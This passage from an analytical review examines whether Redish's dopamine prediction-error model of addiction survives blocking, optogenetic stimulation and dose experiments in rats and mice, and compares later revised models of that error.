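Rats' preference for saccharin counts against the idea that cocaine overwhelms every other reward from the start, but it is much weaker evidence against an error floor. If each dose raises cocaine's value by 0.005, a rat that values saccharin at 2 and cocaine at 1 would need 200 doses to value the two equally. A rat that always chooses saccharin receives only the two sample doses of cocaine a day, so this would take 100 days.

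The exceptions help Redish more. He cites a 2013 experiment by Perry, Westenbroek and Becker in which some rats chose cocaine even when they could have had the alternative. He identifies them with the rats that overvalue cocaine in other ways, for instance by crossing an electrified floor to reach it. Redish calls the evidence for "runaway valuations" in a subset of users overwhelming. There is good evidence that some animals will endure more than others to get cocaine. But this doesn't show that their values *run away*, in the sense of continuing to rise because an error never goes to zero, since a high but stable value would produce the same behaviour.

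The reply also requires some further difference between individuals, which Redish's original 2004 model didn't include. In that model, D stood for a direct chemical effect of the drug. But cocaine slows the removal of dopamine in resistant rats as well as in vulnerable ones, so if only some rats fail to learn to expect the drug, the chemical effect isn't enough to explain when the floor appears.

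An experiment could settle whether the reply works. As Redish says, nobody knows whether the rats that choose cocaine over saccharin also fail to show blocking. Researchers would identify vulnerable rats by that choice, or by their willingness to accept shocks, rather than by their scores in the blocking test. They would then train vulnerable and resistant rats with at least 200 pairings of both cues with cocaine. Controls from each group would encounter neither cue until the two were presented together. Every rat would also repeat the procedure with food and a different pair of cues, because some rats may respond strongly to redundant cues whatever the reward.

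On Redish's account, vulnerable rats should learn about the added cue with cocaine but not with food, and resistant rats should learn about it with neither. If vulnerable rats showed as much blocking with cocaine as with food, the minority reply would fail for any D large enough to matter over that many doses. If they showed no blocking with either reward, the cause would be how they learn about cues, not the drug. Running a version of the dose experiment with the same rats would be even more informative, because vulnerable rats should then come to value the weaker lever more.

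### Alcohol, opioids and human users

No one appears to have run blocking tests with alcohol or opioids. Alcohol would suit a long experiment. In *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues*, Srey, Maddux and Chaudhri (2015) paired a lever with alcohol 324 times (12 times a session for 27 sessions), then tested whether rats would work for the sight of the lever. Their experiment had no blocking phase. By the calculation above, a second cue added on a schedule that long would gain nearly two thirds of a control cue's value, even with D at 0.025.

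The evidence in people is thin. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling addiction, describes human tests of Redish's hypothesis as "more equivocal" than the dopamine recordings from rats. A study from Mount Sinai found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker brain responses to the outcomes of their decisions, including unexpected rewards. This finding concerns how chronic use affects learning in general, so it doesn't show whether cocaine itself remains unexpected.

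For opioids, the closest evidence is the recording study by Lehmann and colleagues, which found similar dopamine responses to opioid and sucrose cues. In their first experiment, they compared how 21 dopamine neurons responded to a tone that signalled sucrose and a tone that signalled remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid. The rats worked harder for remifentanil than for sucrose on a progressive ratio, so a weak dose is an unlikely explanation for the similar responses. Neurons in rats with a history of opioids also responded more to the sucrose tone, and to a tone that signalled nothing, than neurons in other rats did. A runaway value for one drug cue would not produce this general increase.

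The neurons' firing still dipped when expected sucrose failed to arrive. It did not dip when remifentanil failed to arrive, but Lehmann and colleagues don't take this as a sign that the drug had abolished negative errors. The neurons responded to sucrose within a second of delivery, while their response to remifentanil built up and faded over tens of seconds, so there was no precise moment when the drug's absence could cause a dip. The same imprecise timing makes it hard to say, in any drug experiment, which cue the extra dopamine should strengthen. Researchers can avoid this problem by stimulating dopamine neurons directly, which lets them control exactly when the burst occurs.

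## Does artificially stimulated dopamine ever become expected?

Drugs are imprecise in their timing, and they also have several effects at once. Cocaine changes other chemical messengers besides dopamine, so when a rat learns about a cocaine cue, or fails to, an experimenter can't easily tell which effect was responsible. *Optogenetics*, the use of light to control chosen neurons, removes most of this confusion. Researchers inject specially bred rats with a virus that makes only the dopamine neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and they place a thin optical fibre just above those neurons. A flash of blue light then makes the neurons fire. In Redish's equation, this lets the experimenter leave the food reward R unchanged and add a D of a chosen size for a second or two.

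The method also allows better controls. Some rats receive the light but lack the light-sensitive protein, which shows whether the light has any effect of its own. Others receive just as many bursts of dopamine, but between trials. If only the rats stimulated at the moment of reward learn about a redundant cue, the timing of the burst matters and a general rise in dopamine is not enough.

### Bursts that begin in the second phase

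*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment that Nasser and colleagues cite in their discussion of blocking. Rats learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and each delivery of sugar came with one second of light pulses, 20 a second, to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. A day later, the rats were shown the flashing light alone, with no sugar or stimulation. On its first presentation, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. Averaged over three presentations, the difference was weaker (p = 0.055).

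The same kind of burst also slowed unlearning. When Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water, or gave nothing, rats that received a burst at the usual moment visited the port more than controls did. Some of this difference remained the next day, without stimulation. The stimulated rats still responded less than they had for sugar, perhaps because the burst only partly offset the natural dip in firing. A burst that adds to the prediction error would explain all of these results, without the max operation that Redish used to erase negative errors.

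None of this shows that the burst is impossible to predict, because the rats had never received one before the second phase. If the burst is just an extra reward, it would unblock learning about the flashing light, as extra sugar would.

Steinberg and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by pairing stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats' preference didn't shift, so the stimulation probably doesn't make the sugar itself more valuable. But rats would also poke their noses into a port for the stimulation alone, which suggests that it is somewhat rewarding in itself. Steinberg and colleagues doubt that the rats separately associated the flashing light with the stimulation, because blocking depends on cues competing for one shared prediction error. This is a good argument against two independent errors, but an extra reward that feeds into the shared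 error would unblock the cue just as well.

### Bursts in both phases

In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (2022), Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues removed this ambiguity by stimulating in both phases. If the burst is a reward, a rat can learn to expect it during the first phase, and should then learn nothing from it about a cue added later.

They first repeated the older result in 15 rats. In the first phase of the main experiment, one light (A) came before two sugar pellets 16 times a day for twelve days. From the seventh day, a burst of stimulation accompanied the pellets, giving about 96 stimulated trials in this phase. A second light (B) led to nothing. In the second phase, six times a day for four days, the rats received A with a new sound (X) and B with another new sound (Z). Pellets followed both pairs. Z was the control because B had never predicted food. The four groups of rats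 differed only in the stimulation.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Result for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | Burst with the food after A | Burst with the food after A and X | Learned as well as Z |
| eYFP | Same light pulses, no light-sensitive protein | Same light pulses, no light-sensitive protein | Blocked |
| ITI | Burst between trials | Burst between trials | Blocked |
| BY | Burst between trials, after B | Burst with the food after B and Z | Blocked |

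In the test, rats in the AX group spent almost the same share of their time at the food port during X as during Z. The difference was −0.43 percentage points (p = .916). In each of the other groups the share was at least 10 points lower for X. The analysis covered 36 rats, or about nine a group. (A figure caption gives 44, but the degrees of freedom in the statistics fit 36.)

This is much better evidence than the nicotine experiment's. The control cue clearly gained value, and a direct comparison between the groups was statistically significant (p = .020). Still, a p-value of .916 does not establish that X and Z were equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.7 to +7.8 points, so the test could have missed much of the ordinary blocking effect on X in the AX group.

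In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) comment on a study that may be the published version of this one. That study reached the same conclusion, that dopamine drives learning by producing a prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem more valuable.

### Unexpected for 96 trials, or for good?

Usypchuk and colleagues compared two equations. Let k, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the stimulation. If the burst acts as a reward,

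δ = k + r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the value settles slightly higher than it would with food alone. If the burst acts as an error,

δ = (1 − k)[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + k

In this second equation, stimulation adds k to δ and also suppresses part of the brain's own error, because neurons that the light has already driven can signal little else. At k = 1 the natural error contributes nothing, so δ is always 1 and the value grows forever.

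At any lower strength, the value settles. If no further reward follows the food, δ reaches zero when V = r + k/(1 − k). With food worth 1, V settles at 2 when k = 0.5 and at 10 when k = 0.9. The burst eventually becomes fully expected, although this may take a long time.

The table applies the second equation to the experiment, using the learning rate of 0.05 from Usypchuk and colleagues' simulations. The calculation assumes that A already predicted the food fully when stimulation began, and omits discounting, reminder trials and generalisation between cues. On the same assumptions, the control cue Z would end at about 0.46.

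| Strength k | Level where A's value would settle | Error left after 96 stimulated trials | Value X gains in 24 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Never settles | 1.00 | 1.20 |

X and Z would be about equal at k = 0.86, where A's value would eventually settle near 7. So the result is strong evidence that the burst doesn't act as an ordinary reward, because an ordinary reward would have left an error of under 0.01 after 96 trials. But it doesn't distinguish a permanent error from one that fades over several hundred trials. A longer first phase could distinguish them. After 400 stimulated trials, which would take 25 days at 16 trials a day, X would gain only about 0.05 at k = 0.86, but as much as before at k = 1.

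The BY group's results are also hard to reconcile with the error equation. Those rats received a burst along with unexpected food after B and Z, but responded to Z no more than the other groups did. Usypchuk and colleagues take this as a sign that stimulation adds no value to food. But if the burst kept producing error as Z gained value, it should also have raised Z's value, to about 1.0 instead of 0.46 at k = 0.86. The rats may already have been spending almost as much time at the port as they ever would. If so, the comparison can't rule out an increase in value either.

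### Working for dopamine at a steady rate

If no prediction can cancel a dopamine burst, a rat that works for bursts should work harder after each one, until it can't work any faster. Peter Shizgal's laboratory in Montreal tested this, and the rats did not behave this way (Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues, 2019, *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*). The rats earned stimulation by working at a lever, for instance by holding it down for a required time. The trials came in threes. The first offered the strongest stimulation a rat could tolerate, the second a strength that varied, and the third almost nothing.

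In Peter Dayan's simulations, a prediction error that never shrank made the work rate climb to its maximum within a trial, even when the stimulus was fairly weak. A prediction error that faded produced a steady work rate that depended on the stimulus. Real rats also worked steadily, and they settled at a medium rate for medium stimulation, both with light and with electrical stimulation of a nearby bundle of nerve fibres. But recordings showed that repeated trains of pulses kept releasing dopamine, so fading dopamine bursts did not cause the steady rates. At that point, behaviour and dopamine had been recorded simultaneously in only two rats.

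Carter, Cossette and colleagues (2023), in *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?*, report the fuller optogenetic work from the same laboratory. The rats again worked at stable rates below their maximum. They also learned to distinguish situations that differed only in how much dopamine stimulation they had recently received. Carter and colleagues compared the results with simulations and concluded that the dopamine bursts acted more like rewards than like prediction errors.

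But the rats' pursuit of stimulation did rise gradually over days and weeks. A small error floor would produce both this slow rise and the steady rate within trials. In Redish's example, each receipt adds 0.0025 to the value, so 40 receipts within a trial would add 0.1, which would barely change the rate of work, while 1,000 receipts over many days would add 2.5. On that reading, most of the burst acts as a reward that the rat learns to expect, and a small remainder keeps raising the value. However, practice or growing sensitivity to dopamine could cause the same rise, and a steady rate within trials rules out only a large error.

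A steady rate of work is also an uncertain measure of value. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) changed the number of presses that mice had to make for each stimulation. The mice adjusted their pressing as if to keep the rate of stimulation constant. A mouse that already gets as much stimulation as it wants has no reason to press faster when the value rises. Dopamine may also affect responding directly, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. If so, unchanging bursts would help keep work constant whatever happened to the stored value. This direct effect isn't a problem for the blocking tests, because Steinberg and Usypchuk and their colleagues presented the critical cue without stimulation.

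### Dopamine release shrinks when a mouse causes it

The most direct evidence that an animal can learn to expect a burst comes from measurements of dopamine. In *Nigrostriatal dopamine signals sequence-specific action-outcome prediction errors*, Hollon, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained nine mice to press a lever for a one-second train of light pulses, at 50 pulses a second, to dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which lies beside the ventral tegmental area. After about eleven days, they recorded the dopamine that each self-earned train released. They then removed the levers and replayed each mouse's trains to it at the same intervals.

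All nine mice released less dopamine when they had earned the stimulation themselves than when they had not, and the difference was individually significant in seven of them. The light, fibre and recording site were identical in both cases. In other sessions, one press in five produced no stimulation, and dopamine dipped below its resting level when the stimulation would normally have come. Mice with larger dips also tended to have larger reductions in their self-earned bursts. So the mice appear to have subtracted a learned expectation from a dopamine burst that the experimenters triggered directly.

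Further tests showed that the expectation was specific to the action, timing and duration the mice had learned. Pressing a second lever that had never triggered stimulation caused no dip. When stimulation came five seconds late, dopamine dipped at the usual time and then rose as much as it did during playback. When stimulation lasted five seconds instead of the usual one, the mice suppressed only about the first second of the dopamine response. Another group had to press the left lever and then the right. These mice suppressed the response when they completed the sequence, but not when a right press outside it occasionally triggered stimulation as a probe.

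However, the suppression was only partial, because self-earned trains still raised dopamine. The gap between earned and played-back bursts was the same early and late in the session. If the gap had stopped growing for good, the mice had absorbed part of the burst and would never absorb the rest, but one session is too short to establish that.

A partial expectation would reconcile this experiment with Usypchuk and colleagues' result, because unblocking requires only enough of the burst to go unpredicted for the rat to learn about X within 24 trials. Nobody has yet combined the two experiments by recording dopamine while a cue, rather than the animal's own action, comes to predict the stimulation. No cue signaled the stimulation in Hollon and colleagues' playback sessions, so the larger dopamine release there doesn't show that cues fail to create an expectation.

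### Reward at one frequency, teaching signal at another

Some of the disagreement comes from experimenters using different pulse rates. Natural prediction-error bursts run at roughly 10 to 20 spikes a second and last around half a second. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) compared one-second trains at 20 pulses a second in six rats with trains at 50 pulses a second in five. Both groups pressed when each press earned a train. When the requirement rose to an average of five and then ten presses, the 20-pulse rats largely stopped working for dopamine but kept working for food, while the 50-pulse rats worked hard for both.

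Millard and colleagues then played sounds that had earlier signalled either food or stimulation. The sound for food made rats press the food lever more, and the sound for 50-pulse stimulation made them press the stimulation lever more, as though they expected that particular reward. The sound for 20-pulse stimulation did not reliably change how much they pressed either lever.

Yet in another nine rats, adding the 20-pulse train to expected food still produced learning about a redundant sound, an effect called unblocking. The rats that learned most in this test also tended to press most for the 50-pulse train (r = 0.596), which suggests that both effects came from the same neurons. So at close to natural rates the burst seems to produce learning without being much of a reward, and at 50 pulses a second it becomes a reward as well. This fits the results of Usypchuk and colleagues, who used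 20 pulses a second, and Hollon and colleagues, who used 50.

It doesn't explain the Montreal results as easily. In Shizgal and colleagues' example for light, the medium stimulation was 20 pulses a second, and the rat worked for it at a steady rate.

Another finding by Millard and colleagues limits what unblocking can show about addiction. After the unblocking test, they made the food that had followed the sound unpleasant by pairing it with illness, and the rats then responded less to the sound. If the sound had simply acquired value from the bursts, spoiling the food should have made little difference. The bursts seem to have strengthened the rats' expectation of that particular food.

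If bursts work only in this way, an error that never fades need not produce a value that grows without limit, because a rat can't become more than certain that food is coming. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* supports this view with an experiment in which stimulation unblocked learning about neutral events without giving the cues value. But in the experiments in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a cue that accompanied stimulation did gain value, and mice then worked for it. So bursts can probably drive learning with or without giving cues value, and unblocking on its own is weak evidence that a value is growing without limit.

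### Cues and actions

Usypchuk and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results, in which stimulation acts as an error when an animal learns about cues (Pavlovian training) and as a reward when it learns to act (instrumental training). The main experiments fit this explanation, since their own work used cues, while the Montreal rats and Hollon's mice worked levers.

But the experiments also differ in species, stimulation strength and the neurons stimulated, and the choice of neurons probably matters. Keiflin (2019) found that rats would press a lever for stimulation of either the ventral tegmental area or the substantia nigra, but the two had different effects when stimulation accompanied an expected reward. Millard and colleagues' results also don't fit the proposed division. Their 50-pulse train acted as a reward both when a cue announced it and when rats pressed for it, and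 their 20-pulse train was a poor reward in both settings. The division therefore describes some of the results but doesn't yet explain them. A fair test would give the same rats the same trains, after a cue in some sessions and after a press in others, and measure dopamine release in both.

### Where the signal enters, and how far firing can fall

Shizgal and colleagues propose an anatomical explanation. To compute δ, the brain has to combine the reward, r, with the predictions. A signal that enters before that point counts as part of r, so the prediction can grow to match it, whereas one that enters afterwards adds directly to δ and no prediction can remove it.

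In its simple form, this idea fails for both electrical stimulation and stimulation with light. Electrical current mostly excites fibres that don't release dopamine and that may carry the reward signal r, so the idea easily explains why the rats worked steadily. But it also implies that dopamine release should have faded as the rats learned, and it did not. Light acts on the dopamine neurons themselves, so the idea implies that the rats should have worked harder and harder, which they did not do.

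The simple form may be wrong to assume that the subtraction is finished before the signal reaches the dopamine neuron. The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes research that traces the calculation to a circuit linking dopamine neurons with neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of dopamine. If part of the subtraction happens at the dopamine neuron, a learned inhibitory input can weaken the light's effect there. Hollon and colleagues recorded one dopamine neuron that fired less during light trains the animal earned itself than during playback.

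Shizgal and colleagues describe a different route, suggested by Dayan, in which dopamine neurons that the light doesn't reach could fire less and so offset the ones it does reach. But these neurons fire so slowly at rest that they can't reduce their firing by much. A neuron driven from 4 spikes a second to 20 adds 16 spikes in a one-second train, while one that falls silent removes 4. Offsetting each stimulated neuron would therefore take four silent ones, or eleven or twelve at 50 pulses a second.

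This limit could create an error floor even without a max in the brain's equation. If the light reaches half the dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second, it adds an average of 8 spikes per neuron across the whole population. Silence in the other half removes 2, which leaves an excess of 6 however strongly the animal expects the burst. Missed deliveries, which can stop a drug's value from growing in Redish's model, would do little to offset this excess, because the largest dip on an unstimulated trial is 4 spikes per neuron. With stimulation on nine trials in ten, the average error would still be 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = +5. It would reach zero only if stimulation came on 40 per cent of trials or fewer.

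These figures probably overstate the limit. Hollon and colleagues' recording suggests that stimulated neurons can also fire less than the light would otherwise make them. Niv and colleagues' work on dopamine and uncertainty implies that the parts of the brain that learn from dopamine may give extra weight to a small dip. If each missing spike had four times the effect of an extra one, silence in the unstimulated half would offset the whole burst. Whether the limit leaves a lasting error therefore depends on how strongly low dopamine affects learning, which none of these experiments measured.

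### Dopamine recordings with cocaine

Cocaine acts at a later point in the circuit than light does, because it acts on dopamine that neurons have already released. Inhibition at the cell body can reduce dopamine release but can't restore the normal removal of dopamine. If the anatomical argument is right, cocaine's effect is therefore harder to cancel than light's, which fits the double surge that Phillips and colleagues recorded.

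In 2009 Brandon Aragona and colleagues measured dopamine in two parts of the nucleus accumbens, the core and the shell, while rats first learned that a cue meant cocaine. The cue came to trigger dopamine release in the core. Cocaine itself increased brief release events in the shell, but not in the core. In Redish's model, a single prediction error appears at the cue and persists when the drug arrives. The responses in the core and shell could instead come from separate processes, with the core learning about the cue in the ordinary way. The recordings cover only early training, so they can't show whether the shell's response would last.

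Cocaine may also change how the brain computes prediction errors for other rewards. In 2019 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in rats that had previously taken cocaine. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons did not show their normal pause in firing. Their responses to unexpected rewards were smaller than normal and badly timed. The team suggests that the neurons were getting poor information about what the rats expected.

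A missing pause resembles the half of Redish's equation that erases negative errors, but its effects would differ from those of his model in two ways. It would apply to ordinary rewards as well as to the drug, and without an added D, it would make values too high but would not make them grow without limit. For example, a food reward worth 1 that comes half the time would end up with a value of 1 instead of 0.5, and stay there. Because taking the drug would cause the damage, a rat with a long history of cocaine could learn by different rules from a rat on its first few doses. Most blocking experiments use animals with a short history.

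## Can the addiction model be changed to fit the blocking results?

The max in Redish's equation implies that blocking should fade as training goes on, yet rats showed blocking with cocaine. Removing the max leaves the model unable to explain why punishment gradually stops working. A revised model therefore needs a value that rises for a long time and then stops rising. Models from 2009 and 2013 do this in different ways.

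### A threshold that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues kept both D and the max but changed the standard against which the learner measures reward. Building on earlier work by Nathaniel Daw, they subtracted a *basal reward level*, ρ, from every error. For ordinary rewards,

δ = r + V(next) − V(current) − ρ

The equation needs no discount factor, because each step of waiting now costs ρ. When the drug arrives, the error is

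δ = max(r + V(next) − V(current) + D, D) − ρ

Because ρ is subtracted outside the max, the error floor is D − ρ instead of D. If ρ rises to D, the floor falls to zero.

Most of ρ is a running average of reward per step, which moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards each new reward. For the drug, Dezfouli and colleagues calculate the reward that would have produced the inflated error, so D enters the average along with r. The model depends on this choice because r is 2 and D is 15 in their simulations, and an average of r alone would level off at 2, leaving most of the floor permanently in place.

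The rest of ρ is κ, an abnormal addition that rises slowly towards a maximum of 2 with each dose and shrinks with natural rewards. It represents lasting damage to the reward system. Ahmed and Koob had found that the brain's threshold for reward rose progressively in rats with extended access to cocaine but did not change in rats with limited access.

The table tracks the error in the simplest case, where pressing a lever delivers the drug and leads straight back to the same lever. V(next) and V(current) then cancel, leaving an error of 17 − ρ.

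| Doses received | Running average | κ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.06 | 10.2 |
| 300 | 13.2 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| 750 | 16.6 | 0.40 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 17.0 | 0.90 | −0.9 |

The drug's value rises for about 750 doses and then starts to fall. Dezfouli and colleagues' own simulation also peaks and then declines. The value falls because, if the equations are taken literally, κ eventually makes the error slightly negative. This has little effect on choice, which depends on the differences between action values, because the values of the other actions available at the lever drift down too. Without κ, the error would approach zero, so the model doesn't need the damage κ represents to explain blocking.

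The model produces blocking once ρ has caught up with D. If a tone already predicts the drug by then, the error is close to zero when a light is added, so the light gains almost no value. Before that point, the floor is still positive, and the light would gain value whatever the tone predicted. In the lever example, ρ reaches 15 after about 400 doses, though that number depends on how fast the average moves. The model therefore predicts weak blocking in rats with a short history of cocaine and strong blocking in rats with a long one. Redish's reply about a vulnerable minority implies nearly the opposite, since rats that have become compulsive should be the ones that don't show blocking.

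Dezfouli and colleagues also simulated Panlilio and colleagues' experiment. The blocked learner avoided a lever that turned on the light. By their description, the control learner pressed that lever only as often as a lever that did nothing. The simulation therefore reproduces the difference between the groups, but its control group shows no preference for the light. The threshold may be the cause, because a high ρ limits learning about every cue.

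Dezfouli and colleagues call D "compensatable" in their model, which leaves little of the original claim except a temporary floor on the error. This change requires a much larger D, because the drug's value now has a ceiling that is high only if D or r is large. Redish needed a D only one-fortieth the size of the ordinary reward. With D at 15, a severe shock before the drug deterred the simulated learner at first but not after prolonged use. The same shock continued to deter it from a natural reward.

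The threshold also affects choices that don't involve drugs. In one simulation, the learner could take a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of 15 after seven. The larger reward adds 14 but takes six more steps, so waiting is better only while 6ρ is less than 14, or ρ is below about 2.33. A healthy learner that always waits earns 15/7, or about 2.14, per step, just under that limit. A κ of 0.2 is enough to make the learner prefer the smaller reward, and by these equations κ reaches 0.2 after about 350 doses. In the simulations, learners with longer drug histories chose the larger reward less often, as rats do after long exposure to cocaine.

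The recordings by Lehmann and colleagues support only half of this account. Dopamine neurons fired faster at rest in rats with a history of opioids than in other rats. This fits a raised threshold if background dopamine carries ρ, as Dezfouli and colleagues assume. But the same neurons responded more strongly to sucrose, and a raised threshold should have weakened that response, although opioids may differ from cocaine in this respect.

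### Small distortions that add up

Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, dropped the max and spread the drug's effect over several value estimates. A plan such as making tea breaks down into steps such as boiling water, and each step into movements. In their model, each level of this hierarchy has its own value for the same course of action. Abstract plans correspond to the ventral (lower) part of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, and habitual movements to its dorsal (upper) part. Dopamine connections spiral from the ventral part to the dorsal part, so each level helps train the level below.

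In the simplest case, with a single reward at the end of the sequence, the error at each level below the top is

δ = V(level above) + D − V(this level)

Every level settles at the same value for food, where D is zero, but for a drug each level settles D higher than the one above it. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) uses a reward of 10, a D of 2 and a punishment of 16. The table applies those numbers to five levels, assuming that the drug also adds D at the top level.

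| Level | Food | Drug | Drug followed by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (abstract plan) | 10 | 12 | −4 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 (movement) | 10 | 20 | 4 |

After punishment, the plan has a negative value while the habit keeps a positive one. Keramati and Gutkin use this difference to explain why people keep taking a drug they say they want to give up. Early in drug use, the abstract levels control behaviour, so punishment works. With long practice, the estimates at the lower levels become more reliable and those levels take control, so the same punishment no longer works.

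The prediction error reaches zero at every level, so the model learns nothing about a new cue added to a well-trained one, whether the reward is a drug or food. The model therefore fully absorbs the drug reward at every level, although the values it learns are too high.

However, blocking at every level requires long training, because each level lags behind the one above. If all five levels have a learning rate of 0.1, thirty trials with food bring the top level to 96 per cent of its final value but the bottom level to only 18 per cent. A cue added then would gain almost nothing at the top and a good deal at the bottom. After 100 trials, the bottom level has reached 98 per cent, and blocking is nearly complete at every level. Blocking could therefore fail after moderate training for reasons unrelated to drugs, which is one more reason to include a food group.

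The value also has a limit. In the table, any punishment greater than 20 makes the values at all five levels negative, however long the animal has used the drug. With Redish's ratio of D to reward, five levels would raise the value at the bottom by only an eighth, so this model also needs a large D.

Keramati and Gutkin's main evidence comes from Ingo Willuhn and colleagues, who recorded dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A drug cue triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum early on, but in the dorsal striatum only after extensive training. The dorsal response disappeared when the researchers damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. This is good evidence that the ventral striatum helps to train the dorsal striatum, but weaker evidence of the drug's distortion, because the model predicts the same delay for food. A more specific prediction is that punishing well-trained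 rats for taking cocaine should push the cue's dopamine response below its resting level in the ventral striatum but leave it above that level in the dorsal striatum. As Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, this assumes that the brain treats punishment as negative reward, which is disputed.

### How the predictions compare

Dezfouli and colleagues note that their model has no variable for dose, and Keramati and Gutkin do not simulate a change in dose. The dose entries in the table below are therefore based on the assumption that halving the dose halves both r and D. In the lever example, the error then becomes 8.5 − ρ, which is negative once an animal has had more than about 140 doses. In the hierarchy, the range of the five values falls from 12–20 to 6–10.

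| | Blocking with a drug | Value after a smaller dose | Punishment early in use | Punishment late in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redish's 2004 model | Fades as the added cue gains value | Rises | Works if it comes before the drug | Fails eventually, whatever its size |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Weak at first, strong after long use | Falls after long use | Works if it comes before the drug | Fails up to a limit |
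| Keramati and Gutkin | Strong after long training | Falls | Works | Fails up to a limit |
| Rats given cocaine | Present | Falls | Works | Often fails |

Both revisions fit the rat results better than the original model does, most clearly in the dose experiment. Neither deserves much credit for predicting blocking, since Panlilio and colleagues had already published their result. The two revisions differ most over natural rewards. Long drug use makes food less valuable in Dezfouli and colleagues' model but leaves its value unchanged in Keramati and Gutkin's.

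Resistance to punishment doesn't require a D. Keramati and colleagues describe a 2010 model by Payam Piray and others in which vulnerable animals have fewer dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. The shortage slows the critic's learning from rewards, but not the learning of the *actor*, the part that chooses actions. Suppose the critic learns about a reward of 10 at a quarter of the normal speed. By the time its value reaches 10 and the error disappears, the actor's preference has grown to 40. If a punishment of 20 then replaces the reward, both fall by 30. The critic's value drops to −20, but the actor's preference is still +10, so the animal keeps pressing. In this example the critic had completely absorbed the reward before the punishment began, so compulsive use is poor evidence that some part of the drug's effect remains unpredicted. The same mechanism would work for food or gambling.

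Reviews still repeat the original idea. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) describes a drug-induced error that keeps the value function from converging, and suggests that uncertain rewards may do something similar. The comparison fails because the errors from an uncertain reward average zero, so unlike the drug-induced error, they don't make the reward's value grow.

Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, makes the broader objection that models of this kind cannot explain craving or recovery because they don't account for relearning. This is too strong, because in Dezfouli and colleagues' model, the states that lead to a drug lose their value once the drug stops coming. That model has trouble explaining relapse because the learned values disappear too completely. Manu also cites mice that lack dopamine and still come to prefer cocaine, which shows that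 part of cocaine's reward does not depend on dopamine. Redish's equation can include that part in its reward term, R.

### Many possible failures

Redish moved to a broader theory. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) defended the view that addiction can arise from faults at many points in the brain's decision-making process. They had described two systems, one that deliberates about outcomes and one that runs on habit. An uncancelled dopamine error, which would inflate the value of a drug habit, is one possible fault. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, a later paper that adopts the theory, treats an imbalance between the two systems as another.

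This is plausible, since users differ and drugs have many effects. But it makes the theory as a whole much harder to refute, because if a group of rats shows blocking, their addiction may come from a different fault. Even six independent faults, each present or absent, would give 64 possible kinds of user. The list also grew after commentators argued that Pavlovian learning produces actions too, and that social conditions matter. Redish and colleagues accepted both points as sources of further vulnerabilities. They acknowledged that only further work could show whether their classification helps to identify and treat distinct groups.

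Parts of the theory can still be tested. The paper on contingency management, the treatment that rewards people for staying off drugs, proposes that the treatment works by forcing people to deliberate, and that it helps if the alternative reward is concrete and arrives quickly. Researchers could test this by varying a voucher's delay or form while keeping its worth constant. In Redish's 2004 model, by contrast, a voucher competes with the drug only through its value.

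Long blocking and dose experiments with rats that endure shocks for cocaine would test the uncancelled error. If Piray's slow critic explains their resistance to punishment instead, these rats should show blocking, value a lever less after its dose is cut, and endure punishment for food as well as for cocaine. If every such rat showed blocking and turned away from the weaker lever, the uncancelled error would be removed from the list of faults, though the others might remain.

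## When can a trained critic fail to absorb a reward for good?

An artificial critic is easier to analyse than a rat's brain, because its designer wrote the learning rule. It will absorb every reward it receives if strict conditions hold. There must be a finite number of states, and the critic must store a separate value for each one in a table. Rewards must have a maximum size, and the average reward in each state must stay the same over time. The policy must be fixed and must keep returning to every state.

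If the learning rate also shrinks at a suitable speed, the values converge to the correct ones with probability one. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this for a broader class of critics that includes tables. The correct value of a state is, by definition, the average of r + γV(s′), so once the values are correct, δ averages zero in every state, even if the critic can't tell the reward channels apart.

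The proof relies on the target r + γV(s′) always having a smaller error than the values it is computed from. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9, so that its correct value is 10. If V is 0, the target is 1, and if V is 20, the target is 19. The target's error is always 10% smaller than V's, so repeated updates bring V toward 10 whether it starts too low or too high.

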